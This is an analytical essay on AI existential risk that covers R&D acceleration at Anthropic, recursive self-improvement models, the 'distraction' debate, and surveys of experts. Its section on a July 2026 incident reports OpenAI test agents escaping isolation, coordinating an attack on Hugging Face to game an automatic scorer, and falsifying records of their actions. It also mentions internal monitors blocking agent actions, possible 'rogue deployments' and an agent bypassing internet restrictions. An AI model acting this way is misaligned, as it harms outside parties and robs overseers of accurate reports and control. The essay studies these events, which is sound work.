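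Other measures also show a speed-up. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted results it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. El Louadi could reply that people designed those models, so the acceleration is not self-improvement. To answer him, researchers need to know how much of the design work AI does itself.

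### AI that works on AI

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The 26% is the company's own figure, and it measures a share of the work, possibly the easier part, rather than a share of the progress.

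Outside researchers from METR have since examined the pace of that progress. They worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed its researchers and saw results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people.

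The estimate changes with the choice of data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes:

| Data and method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that tests had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's results alarming, but he admits that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. METR warns that the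 index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Readers cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply from the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement.

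Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace of progress doubles, AI plausibly causes a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. In August, the company estimated that the pace had less than doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers leaned towards thinking they had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had now met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration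 it expected from them.

### Why a faster pace may not feed itself

A company can double its pace without starting an intelligence explosion. Thorstad doubts an explosion will happen because good ideas become harder to find and because the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include both problems in a model of AI research. They ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning it would continue even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

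The model starts with the efficiency of algorithms. If efficiency doubles, developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. A gain in efficiency affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps to find it. Three numbers describe these effects:

- *a* is the percentage by which yearly improvements grow when efficiency is 1% higher, without counting any help from AI.
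- *b* is the percentage by which AI's capabilities grow when efficiency is 1% higher.
- *c* is the percentage by which yearly improvements grow when AI's capabilities are 1% higher.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, for a total of 0.9. When efficiency doubles, yearly improvements grow by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.87. They would have to double to keep the growth rate constant, so the growth rate falls by about 7% with each doubling and gradually approaches zero. If *c* were 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 7%.

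Thorstad's evidence about semiconductors concerns *a*. Cunningham and colleagues agree with him that *a* is low. They find that it is well below 1 in industries from farming to chips, and that estimates from studies of software are also too low to sustain acceleration on their own. But most of those industries had no machines that could work as researchers. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks concerns *c*, which will fall if AI can do only some parts of the research, or if there are too few chips to run the experiments it proposes.

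Cunningham and colleagues use the model to calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 15% would multiply productivity by about four, and gains of 9% by about 2.4. They therefore judge that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but they think the 9% is rising. That estimate is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

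METR's later finding of a doubled pace does not refute this, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing. METR is confident only that *faster* growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper on the same feedback, notes that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. One year's pace therefore cannot prove whether progress is self-amplifying.

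Informal polls of Anthropic's staff illustrate Thorstad's bottlenecks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. If AI made them twelve times as fast at 55% of the company's work and no faster at the rest, the company would finish its work only about twice as quickly. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, so the staff may simply have overestimated their productivity gains.

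METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones. But its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if acceleration became self-sustaining, it might be narrow. AI could become very good at improving algorithms without improving much at medicine, diplomacy or running a business, in which case it would not be a superintelligence.

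El Louadi is still right that no AI system keeps improving itself without people. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model. But El Louadi's table of risks lists the current impact of recursive self-improvement as "None observed", which is hard to maintain if one company's pace has doubled mostly because of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might make losing control of AI more likely.

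### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

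Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete because of a flaw in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. They also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

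This behaviour is best described as strategic. The agents divided up the work, one assigned tasks to many others, and they planned around what they thought the scorer would notice. Nobody had told them to do any of this. Their behaviour is also a fair example of Bostrom's instrumental convergence, since cooperation, information and concealment would help with many goals, including passing a test.

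But the agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and they put much of their effort into getting around this check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented it. A superintelligence would presumably plan better than these agents, hundreds of which attacked a company to get around the check when they already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted.

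Müller and Cannon doubt that a program could think of robbing a bank to win at Go but be unable to think that anything matters more than winning. The July agents came fairly close to this. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. A Kantian can still say that they were clever but lacked moral reason, because an agent can recognize that an act is outside its task without judging the act wrong. But the July agents' behaviour fits Dung's view that a system can understand a rule without caring about it.

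METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says this did not affect anything important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes.

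One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. If today's agents will attack another company to pass a test, more capable ones might do much more for a goal that matters more to them, without leaving a record. METR had already found reasons to worry before July, when it examined the most capable internal models at four companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

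A less alarming interpretation is that the test was badly designed. Someone gave persistent agents impossible tasks and didn't isolate them properly, and both mistakes can be fixed in ordinary ways. A commenter on the investigator's post similarly suggests that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped.

This explanation makes the agents sound less sinister, but it won't reassure anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument, because he warned about machines that try very hard to finish a task and use whatever helps, with or without malice. Pointing to better test design is a stronger reply, though companies that run many agents will sometimes give them impossible tasks by accident. Proponents of the two readings mostly agree about what happened in July but disagree about whether ordinary engineering can keep up as agents become more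 capable.

### Whether people can correct it

El Louadi's best argument is that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, and that this contradicts the idea that misalignment must become "intractable". He cites no study for the decline. Even if the rate has fallen, the number of failures could have risen. If agents failed a tenth as often per action but took a hundred times as many actions, there would be ten times as many failures.

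Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions and found that its automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Some of these blocks may have been false alarms, and the monitor may have missed actions it should have stopped. The system also marks roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

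Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. El Louadi could fairly cite this as evidence against immediate disaster from these models. But Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists, so its confidence rests more on the absence of misalignment than on its ability to contain it.

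The company says it could be wrong because its models might have hidden abilities, their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, or they might recognize tests more often than it believes. Researchers who audit hiring decisions face the last problem too, but they can hide the purpose of an audit by varying the applications. Testing whether a model would try to escape human control is harder, because the opportunity to escape has to be convincing without being real.

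Developers can also end a test, retrain a model or withdraw it from use, so today's misalignment does not seem intractable. This is only weak evidence that people could correct a superintelligence, because current systems are still less capable than people in many ways.

No one can calculate a probability of extinction from the number of break-ins in the July attack, because that probability depends on how capable later systems become, what goals they have and what people do in the meantime. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, and their activity wound down after many of their runs ended. A system would need far greater abilities to threaten humanity, and it would have to pursue its goal for much longer, but that goal could be as ordinary as passing a test.

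## Whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, and Undark noted that many of them build AI. Critics replied that such warnings draw attention and resources away from present harms, which is known as the distraction argument. It is a claim about cause and effect, unlike the arguments about how to divide a budget, so experiments and records can test it.

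### How talk could lead to neglect

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
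   - Politicians concentrate their legislation on AI that may exist one day.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI does now.

Conclusion: talk of existential risk from AI distracts from dealing with present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction drew investment to AI. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT attracted the investors and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. They also point out that more attention to one danger need not mean less attention to another, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

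The best-known statement of the argument is Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial from June 2023. It says that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. It also objects that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

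In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) blame the expected-loss method for taking attention from present harms. They think work on these harms and on extinction could be complementary in theory, but that counting all future people makes extinction override present harms.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the digital humanities lecturer O'Sullivan (2025) makes the broadest accusation, that attention, resources and even regulation are increasingly and deliberately diverted to a machine that doesn't exist. Meanwhile, he writes, software tracks the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers and dismisses those who fall behind.

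These writers make separate claims about what individuals worry about, what the news covers, where money goes and which laws governments pass. One could be true while the others are false. For example, voters might worry about biased software as much as ever while their government moves its experts to other work.

Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" also assumes that extinction deserves less attention than present harms. Without that assumption, such talk would not be objectionable even if it did draw attention away from present harms, just as nobody calls a fire alarm a distraction for interrupting a meeting when the building is on fire.

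### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

The claim about individuals is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants. The first had 3,000 people in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

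In each experiment, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third asked all three questions.

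The table shows how reading headlines about existential risks changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a result counts as significant if this figure is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
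| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
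| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their concern about immediate risks rose in the first experiment and did not change significantly in the third, though it should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of worry. Whatever they had read, people in the third experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

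The 0.42-point fall in the second experiment is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It might not reflect a loss of concern, because people can worry about a biased hiring program as much as before and still find it less serious when they compare it with the end of humanity. The third experiment did not repeat the fall. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that the headlines could have lowered the rating by up to about 0.2 points, but probably not by 0.42.

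Some readers have taken this study to settle the question. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Her caution is justified, partly because participants could give both dangers a ten, without having to choose between them as a ministry does when it assigns inspectors. Participants also answered after reading a single set of headlines, while the distraction argument is about years of coverage. By 2024, even the control group had probably seen plenty of headlines about extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of reading five more.

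The experiments also cannot show how institutions behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that the results count against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts them with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Suppose a minister reads about extinction and remains just as worried about welfare software, but moves three of the ten AI specialists examining that software to a project on superintelligence. Fewer people would then examine the software, even though a survey would find no change in her concern.

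### What the news covered

Newspaper coverage of extinction from AI has grown. According to The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, newspaper articles that mentioned an apocalypse hardly ever mentioned AI until 2015, but in 2023, for the first time, more of them mentioned AI than nuclear dangers. But a newspaper can print more articles about an AI apocalypse without printing fewer about bias, especially when it is printing more about AI in general.

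The tone of AI coverage had begun to change before the extinction statement. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the six months after the release, the language of warning became much more common, and writers more often referred to "AI risks" without specifying which ones, so readers could not tell whether they meant job losses or loss of control over AI.

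The most detailed figures suggest that extinction was still a fairly small part of the coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% mentioned existential risks, while 51% mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and election misinformation, and 33% mentioned legal risks and risks to people's rights. Discrimination alone appeared in 13%.

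Environmental damage appeared in less than 2% of articles, so the news did cover one present harm much less than extinction. The gap was wider in right-leaning outlets, which mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles and environmental ones in 0.7%, than in left-leaning outlets, which mentioned them in 6.8% and 2.4%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets concentrated on malicious uses of AI and left-leaning ones on social, economic and environmental risks. Editors' politics may therefore explain some of the neglect of present harms that critics attribute to talk of extinction.

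The percentages in the 27-country study are approximate because a language model sorted the articles' claims into categories. When the researchers checked 1,060 of its decisions, about 15% were clearly wrong. The researchers also had to leave out most articles behind paywalls. Because they combined nearly three years of coverage, their figures cannot show whether bias received a smaller share of coverage after May 2023.

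Even if coverage of present harms declined, talk of extinction might not be the cause. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides reports of harm into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage while others are losing it. Privacy, for example, could lose space to child safety or cyberattacks rather than to superintelligence. Present harms also compete with good news about AI. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies suggesting that coverage mostly follows the industry's lead and contains few critical voices. It also mentions the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thinks that some journalists write about extinction because frightening stories attract readers, and that this does divert attention from discrimination and inequality.

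Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data showing that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as warnings of extinction spread. But ChatGPT probably increased searches for almost every AI topic, so this does not rule out an effect from the warnings. Once general interest in AI is taken into account, more searches about extinction were associated with somewhat more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and somewhat fewer for copyright. Most other topics had no clear connection with searches about extinction.

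### Where the money went

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to research on AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and many of its members rank extinction among the largest dangers. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The two sums cover different periods and leave out many other funders, so they do not show which field is better funded. Both are far smaller than the $25.2 billion invested in generative AI.

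The distraction argument also needs more than a difference in size. It has to show that one field received less because the other received more. Grants to two organizations that work on present harms suggest otherwise, at least in the short term:

| Recipient of Ford Foundation grants | Awarded in 2021 | Awarded in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
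| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.0 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |

Averaged over their terms, grants to the first organization rose from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year, and grants to the second rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. But the later grants came less than three months after the extinction statement, and foundations often take longer than that to change their plans. Funding might also have grown faster if extinction had never been in the news.

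The effect of funding research on superintelligence depends largely on what the donors would otherwise have done with the money. A government that pays for the research out of its AI budget may well have to cut something else in that budget. A foundation run by effective altruists might otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets, in which case people would still have lost help they needed, but audits of hiring software would not have lost funding. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards and colleagues, similarly argues that attention is finite and that extinction by AI may draw it away from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

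Researchers may be harder to replace than money. O'Sullivan says young academics choose to study superintelligence over present harms because it offers more money and prestige. That is plausible, but he gives no figures on how many have done so or what they would have studied instead.

### What legislators did

Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues observe that it dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, which would be hard to explain if concern about extinction had come to dominate policy. O'Sullivan replies in effect that the order placed its strictest duties on companies that train very large models. Both descriptions are accurate, because an order can mention a harm without doing much about it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both kinds of protection.

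O'Sullivan's case is stronger in Britain, where the government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks. But British legislators also warned against the distraction he fears. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and other immediate problems. To show that the taskforce drew resources away from present harms, a critic would need to find work on those harms that lost staff or money to the taskforce.

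The European Union seems to provide a better example. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, but its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still began in August 2026. Job applicants whom hiring software treats unfairly must therefore wait longer for protection, while the EU can already enforce the rules that deal with the most extreme dangers.

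Concern about extinction had reached the EU's institutions. Bareis and colleagues note that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. They add that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned of existential risk, became chair of one of the working groups on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such concerns therefore probably influenced the rules for these models.

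It does not show that they caused the delay to the other rules. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies would need were not ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on businesses. Both reasons would apply even if nobody had worried about extinction. The rules on general-purpose models also cover copyright, and their enforcement began on a date the EU had set in 2024. According to The National Law Review, the law that postponed the high-risk duties also bans AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026, so legislators had not lost all interest in present harms.

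The connection could be less direct. If Nature is right that fear of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete harder, that fear could have made Europe more anxious about falling behind and so more willing to relax its rules. But ordinary commercial rivalry with the United States and China would have had the same effect. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need evidence such as records of officials or lobbyists citing the danger of superintelligence to argue for the delay.

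California is a counterexample to the claim that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. In 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues describe, its governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller ones. In September 2026, the state adopted laws on both the auditors of AI systems and employers' use of AI alone to fire workers. Auditors can look for either kind of danger, but the rule on firing addresses a present harm. Legislators have limited time, and other bills may have failed for lack of it, but California did not have to choose between regulating auditors and regulating firing.

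### Who gains from the warning

Several critics think that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it benefits them. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, said in 2023 that the people who call AI an existential threat often invest heavily in it, and that their warnings divert attention. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that companies use "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also argued that those who want to build superintelligence and those who fear it share many ideas about humanity's future.

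Companies could benefit from talk of extinction. A warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. O'Sullivan adds that it lets executives present themselves as reluctant guardians the public cannot do without. Regulation can also help companies that are already ahead. According to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the American government license companies to train AI models, and the head of a rival company called such licences "kinda moat", meaning they would keep competitors out.

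Loi and colleagues point out that a distant catastrophe also costs a company nothing today. If people can control superintelligence, the company keeps its profits, and if they can't, profits won't matter because everyone will be dead. But a rule against biased hiring software would cost the company money next year.

Swoboda and colleagues find this strategy odd, because companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. Frightening people about AI might lead to stricter laws on all AI. They also mention that former OpenAI employees complained to American regulators in 2024 that the company's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks. But a company can warn about a danger in general while hiding problems with its own models, so this complaint is only a partial answer to the critics.

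The companies' interests also differ. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, another large AI company, was a prominent supporter of the distraction argument. He said speculation about the future should not crowd out current problems. Meta gave its models away more freely than its rivals did, so strict rules on powerful models could have hurt it. Those who reject the distraction argument can have interests too. For example, one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

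### Letters and pauses

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposes a test of sincerity for the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement. If they believe that existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. None of them did. But an executive who fears a future model need not believe that today's could kill everyone. He may also think that if his company stopped, a less careful one would take its place, which is a convenient belief for him but could still be true.

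OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training within a year of December 2025, when O'Sullivan wrote that this way of thinking rules out "any possibility of genuine pause". In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

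These pauses slowed the companies in a race they want to win, which makes it harder to dismiss everything they say about danger as advertising. But the pauses do not prove that the executives fear extinction. A company whose software has broken into another company's systems has ordinary reasons to stop and fix the problem, including lawsuits and government investigations. The break-in was also a present harm with an identifiable victim, so the August pause addressed both damage AI had already done and what more capable agents might do.

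More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees who hold shares could lose money if development slows, so the critics' explanation fits them less well than it fits an executive asking for licences. The letter is still limited as evidence, because signing alongside a thousand colleagues carries little risk and a slowdown that applied to every company could protect those already ahead. It is also better evidence about the people who signed than about their employers.

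Even proof that a company was insincere would not show that its warning was false, just as a sceptic's pride does not show that he is wrong. If a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof will collapse unless she pays him to replace it, she should inspect the roof herself or ask someone who doesn't sell roofs.

People can do something similar with superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to speak freely about AI's dangers, so he had less to gain from the warning than Google's executives did. Marketing might explain why the arguments became popular, but not where they came from, because they are older than the companies. Good published his in 1965, and Bostrom published his two theses in 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded.

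A company's interest matters much more when it proposes a remedy. Even if an independent surveyor confirmed that the roof was about to collapse, the homeowner would be unwise to let the roofer set the price. Likewise, a government that accepts the warning about extinction has good reason not to let the largest AI companies write the licensing rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, told Nature that letters from industry leaders draw "boundaries around who counts as an expert". A government can ask people outside the industry, including those AI already harms, to help write the rules without first deciding how likely extinction is.

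## Surveys of experts and the public on both questions

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think a human catastrophe from AI is unlikely but far from impossible, and many more of them worry about misinformation than about such a catastrophe. Some of the best figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the researchers answered in December 2024 and that AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

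AI Impacts asked how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round, when the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

The median doubled, but opinion changed less than that suggests. People tend to choose round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every 100 had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

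AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the project asks about extinction or something similar in four ways. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the others, so the phrasing made only a modest difference. But all four versions cover more than extinction or leave room for other extremely bad outcomes. A researcher who expects machines to take over the government and look after people like pets could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. Forecasters in an earlier tournament on existential risk put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. These forecasters were a different group, and their question had a deadline, so the narrower outcome may explain only part of the gap.

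The same researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and an even chance on every occupation being automatable by 2098. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks. According to Portfolio, the survey team is unsure why the 56-year gap is so large. If a change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, the 10% estimate for catastrophe is probably imprecise too.

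### Probable, worrying or worth acting on

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. This produced a different picture of what matters:

| Scenario | Researchers who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
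| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| Inequality grows | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly chosen goals | 46% |

This order is puzzling if dangers are ranked by expected loss. Even if only a tenth of a researcher's 10% is for extinction itself, that is a 1% chance, or 80 million expected deaths, and deepfakes are unlikely to do that much harm. She might be thinking of dangers more than thirty years away, which the question about concern excludes. She might also use "concern" only for things she is fairly sure will happen, or not believe her 10% firmly enough to worry about it.

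Extinction ranks even lower when researchers name a worry themselves. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Each person could give only one answer, so the 3% excludes anyone who ranked extinction second. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by contrast, 20 of 25 leading researchers counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Their interviews, held in August and September 2025, were about that subject, and they could name several risks.

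In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, far more than thought that an AI with bad goals deserved substantial concern. These views are compatible, because safety research might cost little enough to be worth doing even if the danger is unlikely, and some respondents may have been thinking of present harms. Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than the current pace, 29% the current pace, and 34% slower.

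### One panel, several rankings

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 international experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey had three rounds, and the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated how much harm 24 kinds of risk would do by late 2030, first if nobody added AI-specific safeguards, and then if governments and organizations took practical, cost-effective steps. They also named the three risks that concerned them most.

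| Risk | Probability of catastrophe with no new safeguards | With practical safeguards | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | Not in the top five |

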